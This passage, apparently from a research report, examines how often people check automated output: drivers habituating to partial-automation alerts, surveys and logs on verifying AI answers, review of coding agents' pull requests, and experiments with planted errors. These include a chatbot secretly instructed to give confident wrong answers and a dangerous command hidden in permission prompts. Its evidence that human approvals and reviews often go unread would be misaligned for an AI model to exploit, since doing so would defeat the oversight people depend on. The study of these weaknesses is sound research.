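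The average of 1.1 lockouts per driver comes mostly from one person, who had 12. Three others had four between them, and ten had none. If the person with 12 drove the average distance, about 860 miles, their rate was 14 lockouts per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.36 for the other 13 drivers combined. Whether a study includes one such driver could therefore change its rate per mile several times over.

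The trend over the month also depends on which warnings we count. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that drivers were looking away and doing other things more than before around the time of the warnings. They had learned how long they could do so and how to stop a warning before it escalated, so the escalation count alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive.

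### Lockouts in a month and over years of ownership

The share of drivers locked out seems to fit IIHS's earlier *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used one of three systems. Around 40% of those with Autopilot or Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not restart.

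The survey covers the whole time people had used the system, though, while the Tesla study covers one month. If each driver had a 29% chance of a lockout every month, 87% would have had one after six months and 98% after a year. The survey reported only 40%, so lockouts seem to happen mainly to a minority of drivers or in the first few weeks. Mueller and colleagues found that lockouts became less frequent over the month. The 29% may also be high by chance, since it comes from only 14 drivers and has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 58%. The 40% includes some people who mistook a temporary suspension for a lockout.

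In the same survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These figures measure attitudes rather than behavior. Someone may feel comfortable and still watch the road, or know the system's limits and text anyway. The groups also differed in age and sex, so the systems alone don't explain the gap between 53% and 12%.

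A substantial share of ProPILOT users said they had never received an attention reminder. This could mean that they always paid attention, or that the system rarely detected when they didn't.

### Newer data from cars that watch the driver's eyes

Ford reports that mileage driven with BlueCruise, its hands-free system, rose 88% in 2025 (Autoblog, *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging*). When mileage grows that fast, rates per mile are more informative than counts of alerts or crashes.

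The largest dataset comes from the University of Michigan and General Motors. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, reports ten months of data from 5,829 customers' cars with the 2021 version of Super Cruise, which monitors the driver's face with a camera. The cars covered 2.8 million miles with the system on, in about 422,000 periods of use. Drivers received at least one reminder to pay attention in 49% of these periods. In 90% of cases, they responded before the system asked them to take over.

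Super Cruise issued 248,883 takeover requests, and 2.1% of these reached the next stage, which disables the system until the driver restarts the car. That is about 5,200 lockouts, or 1.9 per 1,000 miles, slightly above the rate in the Tesla study. But Super Cruise issues takeover requests for many reasons besides inattention, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The 49% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reminders were false alarms.

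Several recent studies give a more reassuring picture, although none of them shows that drivers watch the road as they should.

- Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, followed 27 drivers for 354,768 miles over 14 months. The drivers responded quickly to alerts and showed no sign of getting used to them. This measures how people react to alerts, not what they do in between, and the Tesla drivers also responded faster over time while paying less attention.
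- Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people drive a simulated city route five times with gaze monitoring that followed current European rules. The share of time with eyes off the road stayed at about 20%. That share includes glances at the instrument display, so some of it was ordinary driving.
- Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 6,206 occasions when drivers took back control. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time. The dataset contains only takeovers, so a driver who should have intervened and didn't is missing from it.

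Nkusi and colleagues also tested whether their drivers were ready to act. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. An attentive driver had nearly six seconds to respond. Twelve of the 45 drivers came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including three who hit the barrier. A steady 20% therefore didn't mean that drivers were paying enough attention.

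*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a difference, using four combined datasets of everyday driving. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. The later weeks of the Volvo study showed a difference in the same direction, but in a narrower set of drivers.

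The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found signs that partial automation increased drivers' mental workload, which complicates the idea that drivers simply stop paying attention. Supervising a machine can be tiring, and drivers who find it tiring may be watching closely. Reagan and colleagues point out that the foundation's finding conflicts with their own results and suggest that people who often drive on highways may have more attention to spare.

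### Volunteers, cameras and the choice of road

The two IIHS and MIT studies observed 43 people in total, all of whom had agreed to drive a borrowed car fitted with cameras. People who know that researchers will watch the footage probably behave better than usual, which would make the estimates of inattention too low. The effect has limits, since one of the Tesla drivers was locked out 12 times on camera. Fleet data such as LeBlanc's avoid the small sample and the visible equipment, but they don't include video of what drivers were doing.

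New users may also differ from owners. The Volvo and Tesla drivers had their cars for only a month, and distraction in groups A and B was still rising when the study ended, so long-term owners may be distracted more often. On the other hand, a month is long enough for drivers to test the limits of a new system, and perhaps they would do this less once the novelty wore off.

Comparing people with their own manual driving controls for differences between drivers, but not for differences in driving conditions. In LeBlanc's data, drivers were about twice as likely to use Super Cruise in free-flowing traffic as in conditions where traffic flowed freely only half the time. They also used it more outside cities and in dry weather. They might have eaten or done other things in those conditions even without the system. Some drivers may even turn it on because they want to answer a message, in which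 case the distraction is a reason for using automation rather than a result of it.

A larger study should help with both problems. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) describes a project covering over 230 drivers of cars with partial automation, each observed for up to 18 months. One of the project's questions is whether drivers switch the system on when they plan to do something else.

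### Looking away on an easy road

Looking away for ten seconds on an empty, straight motorway breaks the rules of partial automation. It is also over-delegation, even if the system meets a hazard it can't handle only once in a million miles. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Suppose a driver who is watching always avoids the hazard, and someone dies if the driver isn't watching. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about a fifth of a mile in ten seconds, so the chance of meeting the hazard in that time is about one in five million. Ten seconds of watching is then worthwhile if a death is worse than watching the road for about 1.6 years, which it clearly is.

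A driver who glances away for one second can usually still react after looking up, so watching during that second adds almost nothing (*d* is close to zero). Glancing at the mirrors is also part of driving. A count of over-delegation should therefore leave out isolated short glances but include long ones and runs of short ones like those in San Antonio.

In group C of the Volvo study, the average distraction lasted 18 to 19 seconds with Pilot Assist and 10 to 13 seconds in manual driving. We don't know how much of that time the drivers spent looking away, so the share of driving that was over-delegation could be well below 30%.

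Very little of this inattention leads to harm. In the 2.8 million miles that LeBlanc and colleagues recorded with Super Cruise on, no car sent an automatic crash notification, even though drivers needed reminders in half of all periods of use.

### What carries over to coding agents

The percentages for drivers don't apply to programmers using AI agents, because a programmer can usually review an agent's changes before using them, while a driver can't undo a collision. If programmers watched their agents the way drivers must watch the road, most of that watching would be under-delegation. The closest equivalent to driving is an agent with access to something irreplaceable, such as a live database without backups, because someone has to check the agent's action before it happens.

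The way people adapt to monitoring is more likely to carry over to AI agents. Users can dismiss a permission prompt with a small hand movement, as drivers can a steering-wheel reminder. Tesla drivers learned to make that movement sooner while paying less attention, so faster approvals of an agent's actions wouldn't show that users had become better at reviewing them.

Driving research also compares the same person doing the same task with and without automation, which the published agent logs don't do. The equivalent for programmers would be to compare how carefully they review a colleague's code with how carefully they review an agent's. If they skim both, they are still over-delegating to the agent, but the agent didn't cause their carelessness.

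## Surveys and logs on whether people check AI output

Drivers using partial automation have a written rule about how much they must watch, but office workers and programmers have no rule as clear for checking AI output. Most quoted figures on how often they check come from asking them in surveys. Some researchers have instead logged behaviour, such as clicks on sources or comments on proposed code. The surveys and logs often seem to disagree, partly because of the wording of the survey questions and partly because careful reading leaves no trace in a log.

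### Two out of three employees, at least once

The best-known survey figure is that two-thirds of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 48,340 people, 32,352 of whom had jobs, in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

Employees who used AI at work reported how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" in their jobs. 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% in the headline is everyone who didn't answer never. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reported this as "Many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy", which sounds like a habit, although more than a third of the 66% had answered rarely.

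Employees also reported how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, with 56% answering most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 4% never. The headline could therefore have been that most employees usually check. The two results are compatible. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% (66 + 56 − 100) must have said both that they had relied on unevaluated output and that they verify output most of the time or always.

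We can't turn these answers into a share of uses, because "sometimes" has no fixed meaning. Suppose "rarely" or "sometimes" could mean anything from 5% to 50% of uses, and "most of the time" or "always" from 51% to 100%. The average employee would then verify between 31% and 76% of uses.

The question also covers very different kinds of output. Of the employees who used AI at work, 45% used voice assistants such as Siri. Someone who believes Siri about the time of a meeting has relied on AI output without evaluating it, but that would be reasonable.

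People who use AI more have more chances to skip a check, which affects comparisons between groups. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also to report regularly engaging critically with AI (53% against 40%). Gillespie and colleagues still found more complacent use among trained employees after adjusting for how often people used AI, so frequency of use explains only part of the difference. It may also partly explain why countries differ. In Australia, 57% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, according to University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025).

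KPMG, which helped pay for the research, sells advice on managing AI, and the findings give companies a reason to buy it. The university team conducted the study independently and suspects the figures are too low, because people don't like to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey.

### "Ever", "usually" and "last time"

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. A hundred employees each use AI 100 times, and every use warrants a check.

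| Employees | Number | Checks each one skips | Total skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never skip | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely skip | 56 | 2 | 112 |
| Usually skip | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| All | 100 | | 712 of 10,000 |

The base rate of over-delegation is 7.1% of uses. If everyone answers honestly, a survey gets the following results:

- "Have you ever skipped a check?" 66% say yes.
- "Do you usually skip the check?" 10% say yes.
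- "Did you skip the check last time?" About 7% say yes.

Asking about the last time gives the right answer here only because everyone uses AI equally often. If the ten people who usually skip checks used AI 500 times each and still skipped the check 60% of the time, 22% of all uses would go unchecked. The survey would still find that about 7% of people skipped the check last time, because it counts each person once. To estimate the share of uses that go unchecked, researchers would also have to ask how often each person uses AI and weight the answers by that number.

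An "ever" question is also a weak measure because the share of people who have skipped a check rises over time, even if behaviour stays the same. Someone who skips 2% of checks at random has a 64% chance of having skipped at least one after 50 uses, and a 98% chance after 200. If Gillespie and colleagues repeat their question in a few years, the share answering "never" could fall a lot even if no one has become less careful.

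Few surveys ask about particular occasions when people used AI, but Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Respondents reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. The study doesn't give a base rate, because respondents picked their own examples and may have chosen memorable uses over typical ones. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools to offices.

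### What "always" does to a survey of developers

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people, mostly professional software developers, who had used AI at work in the past year. They rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", where committing means saving a change to the project's history.

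Of the respondents, 48% completely agreed that they always check, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. The headline that "only 48%" always check counts everyone short of complete agreement as someone who doesn't. That is a fair reading of "always", but it is weak evidence of how much code goes unchecked, because a developer who skips one commit in fifty can't honestly claim to always check.

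The report isn't consistent about how it counts agreement. For the statement that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, it adds "completely agree" and "somewhat agree" to get 61%. Counted the same way, 75% of developers agree that they always check their code. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. Someone could therefore quote 48%, 75% or 95% from this one survey as the share of developers who check.

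Sonar sells a tool that checks code, and its report ends with a chapter about that tool. A low figure for checking helps Sonar sell the tool. The question also doesn't define "check", so someone who glances at the code and someone who runs a full set of tests could both answer "completely agree".

According to a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers check whether AI comments on the code they are reviewing are valid. The figure doesn't measure how many of the comments each developer checks. It is much higher than the 48% of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read an agent's permission requests carefully. People may well pay more attention during a review than when a prompt interrupts them, but the difference in wording ("carefully") could explain the gap just as easily.

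### One click in a hundred

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measures how often people click on the sources in an AI summary, using data from 900 US adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary above the normal results. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to such pages, and on a normal search result in another 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits.

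The share of summaries that went unchecked may be lower than 99%, because people can check a summary without clicking its sources. They can compare it with the text of the results below it, run a second search, or already know roughly what the answer should be. The data also miss some clicks, because Pew recorded only the first three sources in each summary and collected them in April, when Google may have been showing a different summary.

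Even so, the clicks suggest that thorough checking was rare. At most about 9% of visits led straight to a page that could have confirmed or contradicted the summary, and people were more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary (26%) than after seeing only normal results (16%). Whether they should have clicked depends on the search, since reading a source is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for the length of a film. Pew didn't sort the searches by what was at stake.

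The fall from 15% to 8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Searches of one or two words produced a summary 8% of the time, compared with 53% for searches of ten words or more. Many short searches are probably attempts to reach a particular website, which end in a click whether or not a summary appears. People also click from pages without a summary to find an answer, rather than to check one.

The same data show that an "ever" question can exaggerate checking too. About 58% of the panel, or some 520 people, had at least one search with a summary, and they averaged about 24 such searches in the month. If each of these searches had an independent 1% chance of a click on a source, 21% of these people would click one at least once in a month, and about 95% would in a year. A survey that asked "Have you ever opened a source in an AI summary?" could therefore find that nearly everyone had, even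 if people did so in only 1% of these searches.

### Questions put to a chatbot

Chatbot companies can see whether users challenge an answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI model classified whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, including checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning.

When Claude produced an artifact such as code, a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations. But they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

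Anthropic suggests that users may accept polished work because it looks polished, or may test it elsewhere. For code, the second explanation seems at least as likely. A programmer who gets a script from Claude can run it, and if it works, they don't need to reply. A user who doubts a factual answer can't run it, so they are more likely to ask about it. The log would then show less checking of code, even though code is the easiest output to check.

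The choice of conversations biases the result in the opposite direction, because the sample includes only conversations with several exchanges and leaves out everyone who took the first answer and stopped there. Some of those people had no need to check, but they are probably the group most likely to skip checks.

Anthropic also found that users who refined their requests were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. This may reflect how engaged users behave, but longer conversations also give users more chances to question Claude, and the classifier recorded only whether they did so at least once.

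### Agents' code and colleagues' code

Code review comes closest to a fair comparison between AI and human work. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that takes effect when someone merges (accepts) it. Public projects record who commented on each pull request and who merged it, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people made with an AI agent received no comment or review from any other person. In the same projects, the figure was 19.8% for pull requests made without an agent.

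This apparently huge drop in checking depends heavily on whose account files the pull request. Only 1.7% of merged pull requests that agents filed under their own accounts had no human comment or review. The person who gave the agent the task counts as a reviewer of those pull requests if they comment at all. If that person files the same code under their own name, Gao and colleagues ignore everything they write, and the count doesn't show how much of the code they read before filing it.

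The rate of visible review also varies by product. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 364 merged pull requests by agents, which researchers inspected by hand. Of these, 79.1% had no visible exchange of feedback and no change by a reviewer. For OpenAI's Codex, only one of 167 pull requests had either, compared with 29 of 49 for GitHub's Copilot. People using Codex probably sort out problems with the agent before opening a pull request, while people using Copilot do it afterwards, in public. This is a more likely explanation for the roughly hundredfold difference than Copilot's users being that much more careful.

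*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of projects can reverse whether agents' pull requests appear to be reviewed less often than people's. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects, 61.4% received no review. But in projects where the data also included pull requests by people, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 34.5% of the people's. The 61.4% seems to come largely from projects that may review few pull requests from anyone.

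Many of those reviews came from other AI systems. Humans reviewed 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the shared projects and 30.8% of the people's. Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who wrote such an instruction may have read the code, or may only have seen that an automatic test failed.

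### Who counts as a second reader

Review rates for agents' code have also changed quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people. Figures from the first months of coding agents are therefore a poor guide to later practice.

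The next table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged over projects for the whole period. For an agent's pull request, "the author" is the person who set the agent to work.

| Humans involved in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

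Someone independent reviewed 25% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of the people's, if the agent is treated as a tool and its user as the author. The figure for agents rises to 66% if the agent is treated as the author, because a review by its user then counts as independent. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

The second reading is more relevant to over-delegation to AI, which depends on whether a person checked the machine's work. The first measures whether a colleague also looked, which companies care about too. But "only the author" includes everyone from a user who tested the code for an hour to one who typed "looks good". The 34.5% in the first row is far above the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and gives a project with three pull requests as much weight as one with thousands.

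Projects seem to skip reviews selectively. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their code reorganisations and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's work, the shares ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. If so, some of this unchecked use is reasonable, although a bad test can hide a fault for a long time.

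Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, found that in five projects someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Nearly all approved pull requests were merged in both groups. Of those without approval, 12% of agents' and 61% of people's were merged, and people usually merged their own. These figures imply that about 19% of agents' merged pull requests lacked outside approval, compared with 36% of people's. Almost all the agent pull requests came from one product, Devin.

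A few heavy users can also account for most of a gap in review rates. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Most people's AI code got as much review as anyone else's, but code from some of the most prolific contributors got less. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in only 17% of pull requests by mid-2026 and call this a minimum, so the group without such signs must contain a good deal of AI code.

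### More code for the same number of comments

People can also keep reviewing code but comment on it less. In Bodkin's data, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI, and to 46% for other pull requests.

Reviewers may be putting in the same effort as before but spreading it over more code. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much, so even if reviewers had written as many comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the old level.

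*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern inside one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

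| Share of pull requests with… | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of the firm's code that no second person checked depends on how often reviewers read the changes they approved without comment. If they always did, the share rose from 11% to 32%, and if they never did, it rose from 61% to 79%. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between, since a reviewer who reads a good change carefully often has nothing to add.

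The decline was not specific to AI code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers had too much code to review, regardless of who wrote it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approvals of people's pull requests in the same projects declined, which suggests that the change is specific to agents. The paper interprets it as habituation, meaning that reviewers came to approve by reflex, but they could also have learned which of an agent's mistakes matter, or how to give it tasks it can handle. The result is compatible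 with the rising review rate in Agarwal's data, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes lighter.

Review comments can also overstate how much people check AI output. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 39% and 46% used it to generate review comments that they then looked over. Logs count a comment from a person's account as human review, but AI may have written both the comment and the code.

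### Few reverts, but what would a revert show?

At the company in He's study, reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. We would expect more reverts if the company had let through much more bad code. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is some evidence that the missing reviews weren't needed, especially because an AI reviewer now looked at most of the code and may have left fewer mistakes for a person to find.

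But the test isn't very sensitive. Suppose developers eventually revert 1% of the code changes that a person reviewed and 2% of those that nobody did. If the unreviewed share rises from 11% to 32%, the overall revert rate goes from 1.11% to 1.32%. Skipping review would double the risk for each change, but the overall rate would rise by less than a fifth, and other developments at the firm could easily hide an increase that small.

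A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than patch it. Security holes and confusing code can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and note that reverts miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

### Drafts that doctors use or ignore

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and the software can store both the draft and what the clinician did with it. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) reports that clinicians in a five-week pilot at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts.

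A clinician who ignores a draft and writes their own reply can't have over-delegated, so over-delegation was possible in at most a fifth of those drafts. Within that fifth, edits don't reliably show whether the clinician checked the draft. One doctor may check "Your results are normal" against the patient's file and send it unchanged, while another may fix the greeting and miss a wrong dose further down. Using edits to judge whether a draft was checked would misclassify both doctors, so some researchers have planted errors in drafts instead.

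### Whether people check as much as they say

The surveys and the code-review logs mostly measure different checks. Sonar asked developers whether they check their own AI-assisted code before committing it, while the logs record whether anyone responded after it became a pull request. A developer can truthfully say "always" even if no colleague looks at the code, so the 32% of pull requests without human review in He's data doesn't show that Sonar's respondents exaggerated. There are also signs of checking before the pull request, such as the large share of agent code that developers in the *SWE-chat* data didn't keep.

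Gillespie's survey and Pew's browsing data aren't directly comparable either, because the survey asked employees about verifying AI output at work, while Pew mostly recorded ordinary people looking things up. Employees who verify AI output "most of the time" when preparing a report could still ignore the sources for nearly every search they make at home.

People probably overstate how often they do any given kind of check. Saying they check makes them look responsible, and skipped checks are easy to forget because usually nothing goes wrong. Logs undercount checks because they miss people who read the output without clicking anything. If a survey and a log covered the same check, the true rate would most likely lie between them, closer to the log for checks that require a click and closer to the survey for those that require only reading.

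Headlines about these surveys often overstate how much AI output goes unchecked, whereas the answers tend to understate it. If the 66% and the "only 48%" are read as shares of AI uses, both could greatly exaggerate the unchecked share, even if every respondent slightly overstated their own checking.

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks people how often they check AI output and also records how often the same people do. Such a study wouldn't be difficult to run. Pew's browsing data come from members of a survey panel, so Pew could ask them how often they open the sources in AI summaries and compare their answers with their clicks. A software company could ask reviewers, just after some of their approvals, whether they had read the whole change, and then check how long they had it open. If a reviewer said yes after approving 400 lines in six seconds, we would have reason to doubt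 the other answers too.

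## Experiments with planted errors: how often people catch what they should

Researchers can show people work that contains a planted mistake and count how many let it through. This gives better evidence of how carefully people check than a log does, since a log of a code change approved without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read every line or none. Because the researchers chose the mistake, they know it is one and don't have to wait for a judge or a customer to notice it.

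The result is a miss rate, the share of planted errors that people accept. Some of these people never looked, and others looked but didn't see the problem. If *r* is the share of people who read the item and *d* is the chance that a reader spots the error, then

miss rate = 1 − *r* × *d*.

The miss rate is therefore normally an upper limit on the share of people who skipped the check.

### Right alone, wrong with advice

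A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have got it wrong without help. To separate the two cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Over-reliance in their sense means following wrong advice after being right alone:

over-reliance = right first answers that people gave up for wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

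Suppose that an AI gives wrong advice on 100 questions.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong | 2 | 38 | 40 |

Over-reliance is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Some researchers would instead report 53%, because 53 of the 100 final answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this broader measure and ten used the narrower one.

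Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. Participants who got the AI's verdict without an explanation switched from a right answer to a wrong one 28% of the time. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 70% of the time, so under-reliance was the more common mistake.

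Even the 28% figure needs careful interpretation. With two options, participants got only 55.5% of first answers right, so many of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses, and dropping a guess because an AI disagrees isn't obviously wrong. People who use a chatbot also rarely write down their own answer first, and having to do so may make them think harder than usual.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

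People responding to a permission prompt haven't given a first answer to compare with their decision, so a test can only count approvals. Anthropic tested 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

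Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%) refused the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The full breakdown can be calculated from Anthropic's counts of the cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed.

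| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

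Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in the same test, which makes these catch rates harder to interpret. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused routine commands at a similar rate, they refused the dangerous one four or five times as often, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

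The most serious problem with applying the 13.6% to real users is that the testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and deleting a folder in a test environment does little harm. Reading a prompt is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, and here *L* was close to zero, so the 910 people who approved the command may not have over-delegated at all. A programmer with a week of unsaved work on the same machine has much more reason to read the prompt, and would presumably do so more often.

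On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted command was easy to recognise as dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look like any other. The testers' responses also fit the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), in which 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

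Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. A second planted command would have helped to show which was true. Nearly all the testers who caught the first command would also catch the second if the careful readers were always the same people, but only about 14% of them would if everyone read prompts at random.

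The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but the timing of the planted prompt could also explain it. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose that timing. If the prompt came after a set time, testers who clicked through quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the group that had seen 50 or more would contain the people who were most careless from the start.

Since Anthropic was promoting auto mode, it may have picked commands that its classifier recognises well, even without meaning to. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part, not for the choice of commands. A fairer choice seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points, but someone who doesn't sell a coding agent should repeat the test.

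### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people catch wrong answers to reasoning questions. Each of the seven questions had a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others with full confidence.

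People opened the chat on about half of the questions. When they did and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

The 80% figure isn't an over-reliance rate, because people working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right, and many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. When the available chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 14.3 points lower, at 31.5%, so people lost 31% of the answers they would have got right alone. This includes questions on which the person didn't open the chat. If the whole loss came from the 52.8% of questions on which they did, and they would otherwise have scored 45.8% on those, they lost about 59% of the answers they would have got right. The experiment therefore gives 80%, 59% or 31%, depending on what we count.

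Another of their experiments is relevant to the low stakes in Anthropic's test. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. If similar bonuses and feedback doubled the catch rate of Anthropic's testers from 13.6% to about 27%, the testers would still approve most dangerous commands.

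We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Feedback alone can matter a great deal, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time so far was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Programmers get some feedback from their work, but none from a harmful command that causes no visible damage.

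A higher catch rate can also come from rejecting more advice overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in 25% of trials. People rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice with one interface and 35.4% with another. But they also rejected more of the right advice with the first interface (32.2% versus 22.6%), so they were more sceptical in general but not noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong.

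### People who caught most errors

Some groups do much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems, which made natural mistakes rather than planted ones. When teams started with the right answer, the AI misled them only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to take useful help, so they erred more on the side of distrust.

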